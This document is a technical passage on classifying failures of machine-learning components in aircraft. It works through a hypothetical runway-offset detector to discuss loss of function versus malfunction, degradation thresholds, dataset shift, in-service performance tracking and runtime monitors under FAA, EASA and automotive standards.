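A component has lost its function if no output arrives or if the output is marked invalid. It has malfunctioned if the output arrives on time and is marked valid but does not meet the requirement. A late output counts as a loss of function if the receiving equipment discards it, and as a malfunction if the equipment uses it. An output that arrives on time, is marked valid and meets the requirement gives no evidence of a failure.

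An output marked invalid is a loss of function even if the value was correct, because the pilot cannot use it. The FAA recommends removing failed primary flight information from the display or putting an X through it so the crew will not rely on it. The test also assumes that the detector is inside its operational design domain. If that domain ends at dusk and the detector blanks the display then, it is working as intended, although the pilot still has no offset.

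For the runway detector, the fourth question is how the prediction error compares with the requirement threshold, which is one metre in the earlier example. This test cannot reveal a gradual decline, because such a decline shows only across many outputs.

Onboard equipment can answer the first three questions during the approach. Answering the fourth requires the true offset, which nobody knows in flight, so a runtime monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a disagreement with another sensor. This is why, in practice, malfunctions are harder to handle than losses of function.

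The second question matters because the aircraft keeps moving. Suppose an estimate is 40 centimetres off for the image it came from, and the aircraft is drifting sideways at 1.5 metres per second in the direction that adds to the error. The drift uses up the remaining 60 centimetres of the allowance in 0.4 seconds. After that, the estimate is too far from the aircraft's actual position, even though it was accurate enough for its image.

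The table applies the test to eight cases. For the last two, the network also needs a yes-or-no output for whether a runway is in view, and the display shows an offset only if that output is yes.

| Case | Delivered? | On time? | Marked valid? | Within requirement? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor halted, display blank | No | – | – | – | Loss of function |
| Output late | Yes | No | Yes | Does not matter | Loss if the display discards it; malfunction if the display shows it as current |
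| Output marked invalid | Yes | Yes | No | Does not matter | Loss of function |
| Last value repeated | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Only until the aircraft moves away | Malfunction |
| Constant value whatever the input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by luck | Malfunction |
| Believable wrong offset | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Malfunction |
| Runway missed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Malfunction of the model; loss of the offset display |
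| Runway reported where there is none | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Malfunction |

A halted processor belongs in the first row only if the display goes blank, which makes the loss visible. If the display keeps showing the last figure it received, the failure is the fourth case, a malfunction, and the pilot may believe the old figure.

Judging outputs one at a time can at first miss a fault that produces repeated or constant values. If the detector sticks at 3 metres right while the aircraft is 3 metres right, its output stays within the requirement until the aircraft has moved more than a metre, even though the detector could no longer function as intended from the moment it stuck.

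A detector that always shows zero could go undetected for much longer, because pilots try to fly along the centreline. If the true offsets follow a normal distribution around the centreline with a standard deviation of one metre, a constant zero is within the one-metre threshold on 68% of images. It is wrong on the rest, when the aircraft is further off the centreline and the pilot needs a correct reading. A model can move towards this behaviour in training, because guessing near zero keeps the average error low when most of the training images come from well-flown approaches. Engineers therefore also have to check whether the output changes when the input does.

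### The missed runway

When the detector misses a runway, the network detects no runway in an image that contains one. Its output is on time and marked valid but wrong, so the network has malfunctioned. The display then shows no offset, which is a loss of the function "show lateral offset from the centreline". The pilot sees the same blank field as after a processor halt.

Both descriptions are correct because they refer to different functions. The network malfunctioned by giving a wrong answer about the image, while the display lost its function of showing the pilot a number. An analyst therefore has to name the function before classifying a missed runway as a loss or a malfunction.

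Several published assessments classify a missed detection by its effect at the higher level. In Pai's example, missed signs contribute to the loss of the alert. Forsberg and colleagues draw separate fault trees for loss and malfunction. A fault tree is a diagram of the events that can combine to cause a failure condition. Their loss tree includes a network that detects nothing, alongside hardware faults in the sensors and processors. Their malfunction tree requires both that the network's side supply a wrong object and that the stored airport data used as a cross-check be corrupt or out of date. The notional hazard table in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* lists "runway not detected" as the failure mode of a function called "provide runway detection". The table classifies this failure as major, with a permitted probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach.

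A miss by the network may also have no effect at the next level of the system. Pai's network produces a separate output for each image, and the post-processing confirms a sign if enough of 12 outputs are positive. One miss among the 12 is a malfunction of the network, but the constituent may still work as intended. The Smart Eye's network can overlook several kinds of reference object without depriving the pilot of the necessary information, because at 100 feet any one of seven kinds is enough for the pilot to continue.

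A loss of function at the detector can also become a malfunction at the display. This happens if the detector correctly marks its output invalid but the display software reads the missing number as zero. The pilot then sees 0.0 and believes that the aircraft is on the centreline.

The wording of a display message can change whether a missed runway counts as a loss of function or a malfunction. A blank field gives the pilot no information about the runway, but the words "no runway ahead" would give false information, and the miss would then be a malfunction at the display too.

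The FAA asks manufacturers to look for failure conditions at more than one level, including the whole aeroplane and each system. So each entry in the analysis of a learned component should state the function as well as the failure. Otherwise, a runway that the network misses may appear both as a malfunction of the network and as a loss of the display, and the analyst may count it twice.

The level also affects which probability limit applies. A missed runway and a false one are both misclassifications by the same network. But a miss leaves the display blank, while mistaking a taxiway for a runway gives the pilot an offset measured from the taxiway, which may call for a much stricter limit. A single limit for all misclassifications would either allow far too many false runways or be stricter than necessary for misses. Engineers can often trade one kind of mistake for the other by requiring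 more evidence before the network reports a runway, which produces fewer false runways and more blank displays.

Severity also depends on how the output is used. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes three uses of a system that detects and classifies airport signs. As part of an electronic flight bag, the pilots' reference device, it can have development assurance level D. As a safety monitor it needs level C, and when it supplies data to a system that steers the aircraft autonomously, it needs level B or A. The same misread sign would affect a different function in each case.

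### Content, timing and halt failures

Dependability theory first classifies failures by what is wrong with the service, rather than by loss and malfunction. In a content failure the information is wrong, and in a timing failure it arrives early or late. If both content and timing are wrong, the failure is either a halt, in which the output stops changing, or an erratic failure, in which outputs keep coming but make no sense.

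Most of the runway detector's cases fit these categories. The 9-metre mistake is a content failure, as are a missed runway and a false runway at the network's output. A late estimate is a timing failure. But halt failures include both silence and a stuck value, because in both cases the user sees no further activity. The difference matters to a pilot, because silence leaves the display blank while a stuck value leaves a number that may look normal. Someone who translated "halt failure" as "loss of function" would therefore give a frozen offset too mild a class.

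The theory handles this by classifying failures separately according to whether the system signals them to its users. A stuck value is a signalled failure if it comes with a warning, and unsignalled otherwise. Aviation's two terms partly combine these distinctions, since loss of function covers both a missing output and one openly marked invalid. That is convenient in a hazard assessment, where an analyst mostly wants to know what the crew will do. Keeping the distinctions separate is more useful for finding the cause, because a missing output and one marked invalid usually come from different parts of the system.

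In a system with more than one user, a failure is consistent if all users receive the same incorrect service, and inconsistent if some receive something different. This distinction matches the FAA's attitude classes well. Misleading information on one primary display is an inconsistent failure, which the pilots may notice by comparing instruments. The same false information on both displays is a consistent failure and belongs in the more severe class.

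### The car industry's list of function failures

Carmakers use a more detailed list from a 2019 FMEA handbook by two industry bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the Verband der Automobilindustrie (VDA) in Germany. It describes failures by what happens to a function, so engineers can apply it before they have decided how to build the system. There are seven types:

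- no function, such as a blank offset display;
- partial function, such as offsets only for the left half of the runway;
- degraded function, a loss of performance over time;
- intermittent function, such as an offset that comes and goes;
- unintended function, such as an offset when there is no runway;
- exceeding function, such as an offset that is too large;
- delayed function, such as an offset that arrives late.

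*Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) adapts this list to systems that contain learned components, mainly by making the failure types depend on the kind of output. A continuous output, such as a distance, can be too large or get gradually worse. A categorical output, such as a speed limit chosen from a fixed set, can only be right or wrong, so the paper drops the degraded and exceeding types for categorical outputs and counts an incorrect value as a partial function. It also distinguishes failures that affect one or a few events from failures that affect the whole sequence, and adds an eighth type, early function.

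They then compare their types for categorical outputs with the content and timing failures of dependability theory. A wrong value delivered on time is a partial function, and a missing value is no function. A correct but late value could be either an intermittent function or no function, depending on whether the system can compensate for the delay. Campean and colleagues see this as a problem because engineers would have to judge a failure's effect to name its mode. They propose grading delays in the specification beforehand. For the runway detector, the specification could state that the display tolerates a delay of up to 0.4 seconds and discards anything later.

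They tried the extended list on one case, an adaptive cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to match. The sign-recognition system has two outputs, the speed limit and the distance to the point where it begins to apply. They analyze the outputs separately because the system can report the correct limit but overestimate the distance, or report a wrong limit with the correct distance. The runway detector also has both a categorical output, whether a runway is in view, and a continuous one, the offset.

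The cruise-control case also shows how a loss of function can cause a malfunction one level up. Drivers of existing systems complain that their cars miss signs and so drive too fast. If the recognition system misses a sign and reports no new limit, the recognition function is lost. But the cruise control keeps working and holds the old speed, which is now illegal. The driver may not notice, because nothing has switched off.

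Campean and colleagues conclude that their categories worked well, but they applied the list themselves, on paper, to a feature at the concept stage. They describe the case as a preliminary validation. They claim that the "early function" type will lead different teams to classify the same event in the same way, but a case study by a single team cannot test that. The label "partial function" also seems a poor fit for a system that reads a 30 sign as 80. The types do not record whether anyone will notice the failure, so an analyst who used the list for an aircraft would have to add that information before assigning a severity class.

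## Degradation and the point at which it becomes a failure

A component can also get worse while its outputs still arrive on time and are marked valid. Engineers call this degradation. A pump's specification usually states a minimum flow, so a worn pump has clearly failed once its flow drops below that minimum. For the runway detector, somebody has to decide how far off a single offset may be, how long a run of bad offsets may last, and what share of all offsets may be bad. A detector can meet one of these limits and exceed another.

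### Three thresholds for a single output

In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) compare each output with three thresholds. The bound on accuracy is the largest prediction error at which an output still counts as accurate. The requirement threshold is the largest error that the component's requirement allows. An output whose error falls between these two is inaccurate but operationally acceptable, and an output beyond the requirement threshold has failed. The safety threshold is the boundary beyond which an output can put the whole system in a hazardous state. Engineers derive it by taking a limit on the whole system's state and allotting the component a share of that limit.

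Suppose the runway detector has an accuracy bound of 1 metre, a requirement threshold of 3 metres (looser than in the earlier examples) and a safety threshold of 8 metres. The safety threshold could be calculated from the 22.5 metres between the centreline and the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway. Subtracting 4.5 metres for the distance from the middle of the aircraft to its outer wheels, 6 metres for the pilot's steering and 4 metres for a gust leaves 8 metres for the detector's error.

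| Prediction error | Compared with the accuracy bound and requirement | Compared with the safety threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Accurate | Safe |
| 2 m | Inaccurate but acceptable | Safe |
| 5 m | Failed | Safe |
| 9 m | Failed | Unsafe |

The 5-metre error is a failure but not a hazard. On a runway only 30 metres wide, the detector can create a hazard without failing, because the same budget leaves it just 0.5 metres. Errors of 0.8 metres and 2 metres are then both unsafe, although the first still counts as accurate and the second as acceptable. The detector meets its requirement in both cases, but the requirement was written for a wider runway.

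### Accurate outputs that cause hazards

An accurate output can also be hazardous because it describes the wrong object. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways 300 metres apart, and the controller has cleared the aircraft to land on the left-hand one. The detector selects the right-hand runway and reports the aircraft's offset from that runway's centreline to within 40 centimetres. A pilot who follows the display will land on the wrong runway.

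Whether this output is accurate depends on the reference. The prediction error is 0.4 metres relative to the runway that the detector found, but about 300 metres relative to the runway where the aircraft should land. Smith and colleagues judge accuracy against the ground truth or the best value under the training objective, and they note that this reference need not be a requirements specification. If the training labels give the offset from whichever runway is in view, the detector is doing what its developers trained it to do.

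This ambiguity exists in real data sets. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of simulated approach images for training runway detectors. The first version covered only airports with a single runway, but according to the paper, airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. In the new version, a runway belongs to the operational design domain if the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone, which extends 3 degrees to either side, or 314 metres at a distance of 6 kilometres. At that distance, an aircraft lined up with one of two runways 300 metres apart would be inside both cones, provided that the runways start level with each other. Both runways would be valid answers, even though the pilot has clearance for only one.

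Smith and colleagues use the term "hazard contribution modes" for the ways a component's outputs can lead to a hazardous state. They distinguish four modes by whether the output is accurate or "with error" (inaccurate or failed) and whether the performance is expected or unexpected. Performance is expected if the component does at least as well in operation as it did in validation, on inputs that the requirements cover. It is unexpected if nobody anticipated it or observed it during validation.

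| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car measures its distance to old lane markings that roadworkers have removed but that remain visible | Developers knew of a hazardous condition but left it out of the training data or the objective |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem further away than it is, and the car leaves its lane | Unbalanced data, poor modelling assumptions, or validation that neglects the safety threshold |
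| Unexpected and accurate | A drone makes the turn that earns the most reward in training, to the left, where the rules of the air require a right turn | Dataset shift (a difference between training data and operation) or insufficient validation |
| Unexpected with error | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | Dataset shift or insufficient validation, together with the causes of expected errors |

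The case of the wrong parallel runway belongs to the first mode if the developers knew about parallel runways and ignored them. The 9-metre error belongs to the second if similar errors had appeared in validation, and to the fourth if they had not. Smith and colleagues would prevent the expected modes mostly through better data, objectives and tests, and would rely more on runtime detection, recovery and protective architecture for the unexpected ones.

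The paper separates hazard contribution modes from failure modes because either can occur without the other. The 5-metre error is a failure mode that contributes to no hazard, while the offset from the wrong runway contributes to a hazard although the model has not failed. An FMEA that listed only outputs beyond the requirement threshold would miss the wrong-runway case. The paper therefore recommends using hazard contribution modes alongside FMEA.

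The distinction between expected and unexpected is less reliable than the one between accurate and inaccurate, because it depends on what the developers knew. Better testing could move the same 9-metre error from one mode to another without changing any outputs. Smith and colleagues offer the scheme as a guide to thinking, with illustrative examples, and do not claim that it is complete. They did not test whether different analysts would classify the same outputs the same way.

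### One output, a run of outputs or a rate

The three thresholds apply to one output at a time. Suppose the requirement also allows at most 1% of outputs to have an error of more than 3 metres. In the detector's first years, the share stays at 0.5%. Then several airports install a new kind of runway lighting, which the model never saw in training, and the share rises to 2%. Of the 450 outputs on an approach, about nine now have an error of more than 3 metres, up from about two, while the limit allows four or five.

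It isn't obvious which event here is the failure. Each bad output could be one, since a 5-metre error on an output marked valid is a malfunction under the test for single outputs. But malfunctions occurred before the new lights too, and the requirement allowed for them. EASA's definition also fits a single bad output poorly, because the detector may be functioning as intended again a tenth of a second later.

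A run of bad outputs matters more to the pilot than a single one. Suppose the pilot follows the display by moving the aircraft sideways at 1.5 metres per second. One false reading that lasts a tenth of a second shifts the aircraft by 15 centimetres at most, while five seconds of false readings shift it by 7.5 metres. The 8-metre safety threshold makes sense only for an error that persists, because a 9-metre error in a single image exceeds it but is almost harmless.

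The share of bad outputs does not show whether they occur in such runs. In 1,000 approaches the detector gives 450,000 outputs, of which 2%, or 9,000, are bad. These could be nine isolated outputs on every approach, which the pilot would see as a flicker, or all 450 outputs on 20 approaches. The second pattern is more plausible after a change of lighting, because successive images from the same approach look much alike.

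The remaining candidate is the moment when the share crosses 1%. This fits EASA's wording well, because the detector could meet its requirement before the airports changed their lights and now cannot, even though its parameters are the same. In dependability theory, it would count as a dependability failure. The crossing need not be hazardous. If all the additional errors are of 4 or 5 metres, the detector breaks its requirement without producing any more unsafe outputs.

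One drawback is that nobody can observe the share of bad outputs crossing the 1% limit when it happens, because the share can only be measured over many outputs. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the crossing as a latent failure. An analyst would use runs of bad outputs to assess the effect on a particular approach, and the 1% limit to decide whether the detector as a whole has failed. Single bad outputs would count as malfunctions that the limit allows.

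The SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM), published for automated driving in 2024, uses the sequence of errors as its basic unit. SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448. STEAM defines a hazardous error sequence as a series of errors over time that leads the vehicle to behave dangerously. A hazardous error pattern describes a set of such sequences by their size and timing. For a car approaching an obstacle, the pattern might be the total time the detector misses the obstacle, whether in one stretch or several. A brief miss may do no harm because the car can brake harder afterwards.

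Whether to measure the total time of bad output or its longest unbroken stretch depends on the system around the component. A car that repeatedly loses sight of an obstacle uses up braking distance it cannot recover, so the total time matters. For the runway detector, the longest unbroken stretch is probably the better measure, because a pilot who gets correct offsets between two bad stretches can steer back towards the centreline.

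STEAM also separates conditions that change the component's input from conditions that change the harm its errors could cause. For the runway detector, the colour of the lights affects the image but not the consequences of drifting off course, a crosswind affects mainly the drift, and a narrow runway affects both the image and the consequences. An analyst can use this division to assess how serious a run of errors would be before examining what might cause it.

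### From a system requirement to a component's threshold

The 3 metres and the 1% in the example are invented, but a manufacturer would have to justify its own figures. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that safety arguments for automated cars often leave this step out. One earlier template included sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them. The template did not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

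Salay and colleagues start with an upper limit on crashes caused by misperception and divide it among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario in which dangerous behaviour would lead to a crash with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause this behaviour. In one of their examples, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If its detector misses an oncoming car for several images in a row, or misjudges that car's position, the turn may begin too early. The same misses on an empty stretch of road may be harmless, and harmless misperceptions do not count in the safety argument.

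In simplified form, the argument for one pattern is

*P*(harm) = *P*(*S*) × *P*(*M* | *S*) × *P*(harm | *S*, *M*),

where *S* is the scenario and *M* the sequence of misperceptions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the runway detector may cause harm on at most 10⁻⁷ of approaches. Let *S* be an approach on which the pilot cannot judge the offset by eye, which happens once in 100 approaches. Let *M* be an error of more than 8 metres for at least five seconds, and suppose that one such case in ten ends in harm. The permitted probability of *M* on these approaches is then 10⁻⁷ / (10⁻² × 10⁻¹) = 10⁻⁴.

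The next step is to divide this limit among conditions that affect only perception. If 5% of the approaches in *S* involve low sun on wet asphalt, the designers could permit about 1.8 × 10⁻³ on those approaches and 10⁻⁵ on the rest, because 0.05 × 1.8 × 10⁻³ + 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ is roughly 10⁻⁴. Engineers can then compare the test results for each condition with its own limit.

Finally, Salay and colleagues convert each limit on sequences into limits on errors in single images, which machine-learning engineers usually measure. The result depends heavily on whether errors in successive images are independent. If they were, a detector could be wrong by more than 8 metres in three images out of four and still meet the limit of 10⁻⁴, because 50 such errors in a row would be rare enough. In practice, whatever misleads the detector in one image is probably still there in the next, so the permitted share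 of bad images must be far smaller.

The derivation makes its assumptions explicit, but they still have to be justified. Someone has to show that the list of patterns covers every hazardous sequence, because a pattern that nobody thought of gets no limit. Salay and colleagues also assume that the other components work as designed, though they allow for adding, for example, a failure rate for the camera. The list would have to include the new runway lights as a condition, but nobody had a reason to add that condition before airports installed the lights.

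### The car industry's category for hazards without a fault

Carmakers don't need to decide whether the detector failed when the lights changed. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle departs from its specified behaviour, and ISO 21448 covers those that arise from a functional insufficiency. This can be an insufficiency of specification, meaning developers specified the wrong thing, such as a detection range too short for the roads where the car will drive. It can also be a performance insufficiency, meaning the technology does not do the job well enough, as when a detector misses too many obstacles. A triggering condition, such as bad weather or an unusual object, activates the insufficiency and leads to hazardous behaviour.

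Both difficult cases for the runway detector fit easily. The offset from the wrong parallel runway comes from an insufficiency of specification, and the presence of a second runway is the triggering condition. The bad offsets under the new lights come from a performance insufficiency, with the lights as the triggering condition. Neither case requires anyone to show that the model changed or that an engineer made a culpable mistake.

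If aviation adopted the category, it would be able to classify wrong outputs that a requirement tolerates, which fit awkwardly among failures, errors and external events. It would also gain a systematic search for triggering conditions. ISO 21448 requires developers to test known unsafe scenarios, search for unknown ones, and continue searching after the vehicle is on the road.

But important aviation rules use the word "failure", so the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition would not obviously apply to a single insufficiency. The FAA's definition of a failure condition covers the effects of failures and errors, so a manufacturer might argue that the probability limits do not apply to a hazard caused by neither. Under ISO 21448, developers specify acceptance criteria for their own system, whereas the FAA's probability limits are the same for every manufacturer.

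A new category would also make some events hard to classify. If a slightly misaligned camera and a model that tolerates misalignment poorly together produce a bad offset, the event is part failure and part insufficiency. Aviation could avoid most of these cases by using "functional insufficiency" only as a type of cause, for malfunctions that no fault or mistake explains. The severity class and probability limit would then stay the same.

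### How a frozen model declines in service

A frozen model can decline in service because its performance also depends on the images it receives. If *f*(*x*) is again the model's answer to image *x*, and *y* the true offset, the share of bad outputs at time *t* is

*r*(*t*) = *P*ₜ(|*f*(*x*) − *y*| > 3 m),

where *P*ₜ describes how often each combination of image and true offset occurs at that time. Freezing the model fixes *f* but not *P*ₜ.

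Smith and colleagues list three kinds of dataset shift, all of which could affect the runway detector. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as with the new lights. In prior shift, the distribution of correct answers changes. For example, a new approach procedure might bring in more aircraft well off the centreline, and a model that tends to guess near zero would then make larger errors on average. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, as with the refitted camera.

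A detector's overall performance can also fall when difficult conditions become more common, even if it performs as well as before in each condition. In the derived example, the detector may produce a hazardous sequence on 1.8 × 10⁻³ of approaches in wet glare and 10⁻⁵ of the others. If an airline moves to a rainier network and wet glare rises from 5% to 20% of the approaches in the scenario, the overall probability of a hazardous sequence rises to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times the limit.

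Ageing sensors are another cause that conventional checks may overlook. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a test set that imitates some of their effects. They took 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways and applied five corruptions (changed brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise), each at three severities, to produce 33,180 altered images. Some of the corruptions represent weather or lighting, and others represent hardware problems such as noise and calibration defects. The recorded position and attitude of the aircraft stay the same, so a check that compares only these with the operational design domain cannot detect the corruption. Similarly, a scratched lens on a real aircraft could make the image much worse even when the aircraft is exactly where it should be.

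### A measured fall in performance

Bougacha and colleagues measured how a runway detector performs just outside the conditions they trained it for. Their dataset contains about 110,000 images from five sources, including satellite maps and flight simulators, with separate airports for training and testing. The detector draws a box around each runway, a step that comes before estimating the offset. The operational design domain consists of approaches between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway, with limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. They also defined an extended band around this domain, where at least one of these values is outside its normal range but within twice the limits.

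Two detectors had the same architecture and training settings, but the first was trained to detect only runways within the domain, while the second was also trained to detect runways in the extended band. Both were scored with mAP50, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of runways found, and 1 is perfect. A detection counts as correct only if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. The first detector scored 0.967 on runways within the domain and 0.908 when the test also counted runways in the extended band. It found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in that band, or just over 56%. The second detector found 7,808 of them, or more than 95%, but scored only 0.870 when the test counted just the runways within the domain.

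The first detector's lower score reflects more than a loss of ability. Its training treated runways in the extended band as things to ignore, so some of its misses may be what the developers taught it to do. Both scores also come from the same images and the same 80,002 detections, and only the list of runways the detector was supposed to find changed. Whether the detector missed several thousand runways or worked as designed depends on whether the extended band is considered part of its intended function.

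A second experiment by Bougacha and colleagues is closer to the case of the new lights. They trained detectors on images from different sources that showed the same approaches with different textures and lighting. A detector trained only on images from one flight simulator, X-Plane, did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from every other source. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average performance. Both experiments used simulated images and compared conditions side by side, so they indicate how sensitive such detectors can be, but not how quickly one would decline over years of service.

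### Tracking performance in service

EASA expects manufacturers to look for such declines. In its survey for the civil aviation chiefs, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context and data quality. Two objectives in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper address this after approval. Objective SA-02 requires the applicant to identify which data to record to help detect trends that could erode the safety margin and to check whether the design assumptions still hold, particularly those about the operational design domain. Objective SA-03 requires metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking these assumptions.

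For the runway detector, the metric could be the share of outputs that are off by more than 3 metres, with a target of 0.5% and a threshold of 1%. The aircraft would have to record the displayed offsets along with data, such as precise satellite positions, from which engineers can work out the true offsets after the flight. Storing some of the images would also help, since EASA wants the data to let engineers find the root cause and trigger corrective action.

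The evaluation period has to be long enough to separate a decline from chance. A single approach would give four or five bad outputs at the 1% limit and nine at the new level of 2%, which is too small a difference to be reliable. Twenty approaches would give about 90 and 180. If outputs were independent, chance would typically move these counts by only about 10. But bad outputs cluster, so the manufacturer would need more than twenty approaches.

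A long period between reviews, however, leaves the decline unnoticed for longer. A fleet of 500 aircraft that each make four approaches a day would make 60,000 approaches between monthly reviews. EASA suggests that aircraft makers could meet SA-03 through candidate certification maintenance requirements, an existing way to propose mandatory periodic checks for latent failures. This supports treating crossing the 1% limit as a latent failure, although EASA does not describe it that way.

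Which approaches are averaged together matters as much as the period. Suppose that 10% of approaches are to airports with the new lights, and that the detector still gives 0.5% bad outputs everywhere else. For the fleet's overall rate of bad outputs to reach 2%, the rate at the airports with new lights must be 15.5%, or about 70 bad outputs per approach. If only 1% of approaches were to those airports, the overall rate would be 0.65%, and the problem would go undetected with a fleet-wide threshold of 1%. The manufacturer therefore needs separate figures for each airport, or at least for each type of lighting.

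Engineers can also monitor the images for a change in their distribution, without knowing the true offsets. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates three tools that do this for aerial images, including how long they take to detect a shift. A quick alarm would let the manufacturer investigate before the next review. But a change in the images does not always make the outputs worse, so engineers still have to measure the errors after an alarm.

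The guidance leaves most of these choices to the manufacturer. EASA proposes using data from service to update the original safety assessment and check whether the aircraft still meets its safety objectives, and expects better methods to emerge with experience. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, concludes that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators.

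When a review finds a decline, the detector cannot learn continuously from the new images. EASA's proposed rules deliberately prevent continuous learning in safety-related AI systems, according to an agency statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The manufacturer can retrain the model on the new lights and seek approval for the replacement. In the meantime, it can remove the relit airports from the operational design domain, which would bring the share of bad outputs back to 0.5%. The detector would then meet its requirement again without any change to its parameters, but only if something prevents pilots from relying on it at those airports.

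## Detecting wrong outputs and turning malfunction into loss of function

A runtime monitor could turn the malfunction at the relit airports into a loss of function. It is a separate check, made during operation, that can mark an output invalid and so blank the display. Reviews of fleet data may take weeks to reveal a problem, whereas a monitor can act on a single output during the approach. It removes a figure that may be wrong but doesn't correct the offset.

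### The exchange in numbers

Suppose the detector produces 10,000 outputs, including 100 that are wrong but that the crew cannot recognise as wrong. A monitor flags 95 of the wrong outputs, but also 198 (2%) of the 9,900 good ones.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs on the display | 9,900 | 9,702 |
| Wrong outputs on the display (undetected malfunction) | 100 (1%) | 5 (0.05%) |
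| Outputs marked invalid (loss of function) | 0 | 293 (2.93%) |

Undetected malfunctions fall by a factor of 20. In return, the pilot loses 293 outputs, about two-thirds of which were good.

If a wrong output that is believed does harm *M* and a blank does harm *L*, the monitor removes 95*M* and adds 293*L*, so it reduces total harm if *M* is more than about 3.1 times *L*. The runway detector easily meets this threshold if a misleading offset is hazardous and a missing one is minor. But aviation rules set a separate limit for each failure condition, so the manufacturer also has to show that the blanks are acceptable on their own.

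As the model improves, the monitor rejects more good outputs for each wrong one it catches. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, the same monitor catches nine or ten of them and still rejects about 200 good ones. A wrong output must then be at least 22 times as harmful as a blank to justify using the monitor.

The effect of the blanks also depends on their timing. An approach of 450 outputs would contain about 13 blanks on average. If they are scattered, the display can hold the last valid figure through each gap, for a few tenths of a second. But if they cluster, some approaches lose the offset for many seconds, and holding the old figure that long would turn the loss back into a malfunction.

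### When a blank display does not help

Turning a malfunction into a loss of function helps when the pilot has something else to use, such as a clear view of the runway, radio guidance or enough height for a go-around, but it helps less when the pilot needs the function at that moment. For the Smart Eye, a hypothetical landing aid that finds runway lights in haze, a loss is minor at the decision height but hazardous below 100 feet. A false alarm below 100 feet therefore counts towards a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

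Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report on a joint project that EASA and Daedalean ran from July 2020 to May 2021. They discuss an architecture from the standard ASTM F3269-17, in which a monitor checks a complex function and a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function when something goes wrong. The recovery function may be the hardest part to design. For example, a taxiing aircraft can brake to a standstill, but that may not be safe on a runway.

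Even a perfect monitor guarantees only that the system detects failures, not that the complex function does its job. With a perfect monitor, a runway detector that was wrong half the time would never mislead the pilot, but the display would be blank for half of the approach. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) considers run-time assurance together with contingency management, which deals with what happens after something has gone wrong.

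Cima and colleagues also object that recognising a wrong output may be as difficult as producing a right one. If so, they argue, engineers would do better to put the extra complexity into the function itself. They therefore want a high assurance level for the network, its filters and its out-of-distribution detector together, even when a fallback exists. The objection is strongest against a monitor that has to interpret the same image as the network. A monitor that uses different information, such as a satellite-derived position, can be much simpler than the function it checks.

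The monitor can also fail. If it stops flagging anything, the display looks normal and the rate of undetected malfunctions rises from 0.05% back to 1%. This is a latent failure, so the manufacturer needs a way to reveal it, such as passing the monitor a recorded bad image before each approach.

### Range, timing and domain checks

The simplest monitors check the output without using the image. They can flag an offset of 2 kilometres, which is impossible on a normal approach, or an estimate whose timestamp shows it is too old. They can also flag a jump of 9 metres between images a tenth of a second apart, which would mean the aircraft was moving sideways at 90 metres per second. Genuine estimates vary slightly from image to image, so 50 identical figures in a row suggest that the camera or processor has frozen.

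These checks catch missing, late, stuck and erratic outputs, but not a wrong figure that is steady and plausible. If the detector shows 7 metres right in every image, there is no jump to detect. A missed runway also passes, because "no runway" is an allowed answer.

A domain check compares flight conditions with the operational design domain. For the runway detector, it might use the clock, the reported visibility, the aircraft's position and attitude, and a list of approved airports. Dario and colleagues note that most such monitors apply fixed rules, which engineers can verify and certify. The check can catch the detector being used at night or at a relit airport that the manufacturer has removed from the list. It can't detect a condition that no sensor or database records, and it accepts every wrong output inside the domain.

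EASA's *Concept Paper* covers inputs outside the domain in an anticipated means of compliance, MOC SA-01-3, in Issue 02. The agency expects applicants to need one or more of the following:

- monitoring that detects when the input is outside the constituent's operational design domain or the wider operational domain of the system;
- functions that let the constituent continue to deliver its intended behaviour outside its own domain;
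- functions that keep the operation safe when the input is outside the system's domain.

What the monitor should trigger depends on whether conditions are outside only the neural network's domain or outside the whole system's. Suppose the system's domain includes dusk but the neural network's does not. At dusk the constituent could switch to a conventional vision algorithm, and the pilot would still have an offset. EASA accepts that the system cannot fulfil its intended function outside the system's domain, and expects monitoring, alerts and procedures for the crew in that case. It also acknowledges that the limits of a domain are much harder to monitor for images than for a few sensor values, and suggests out-of-distribution detection as a possible technique.

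None of this is binding yet, and in September 2026 EASA still had not responded to comments on its first proposed AI regulations, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

### Out-of-distribution detection

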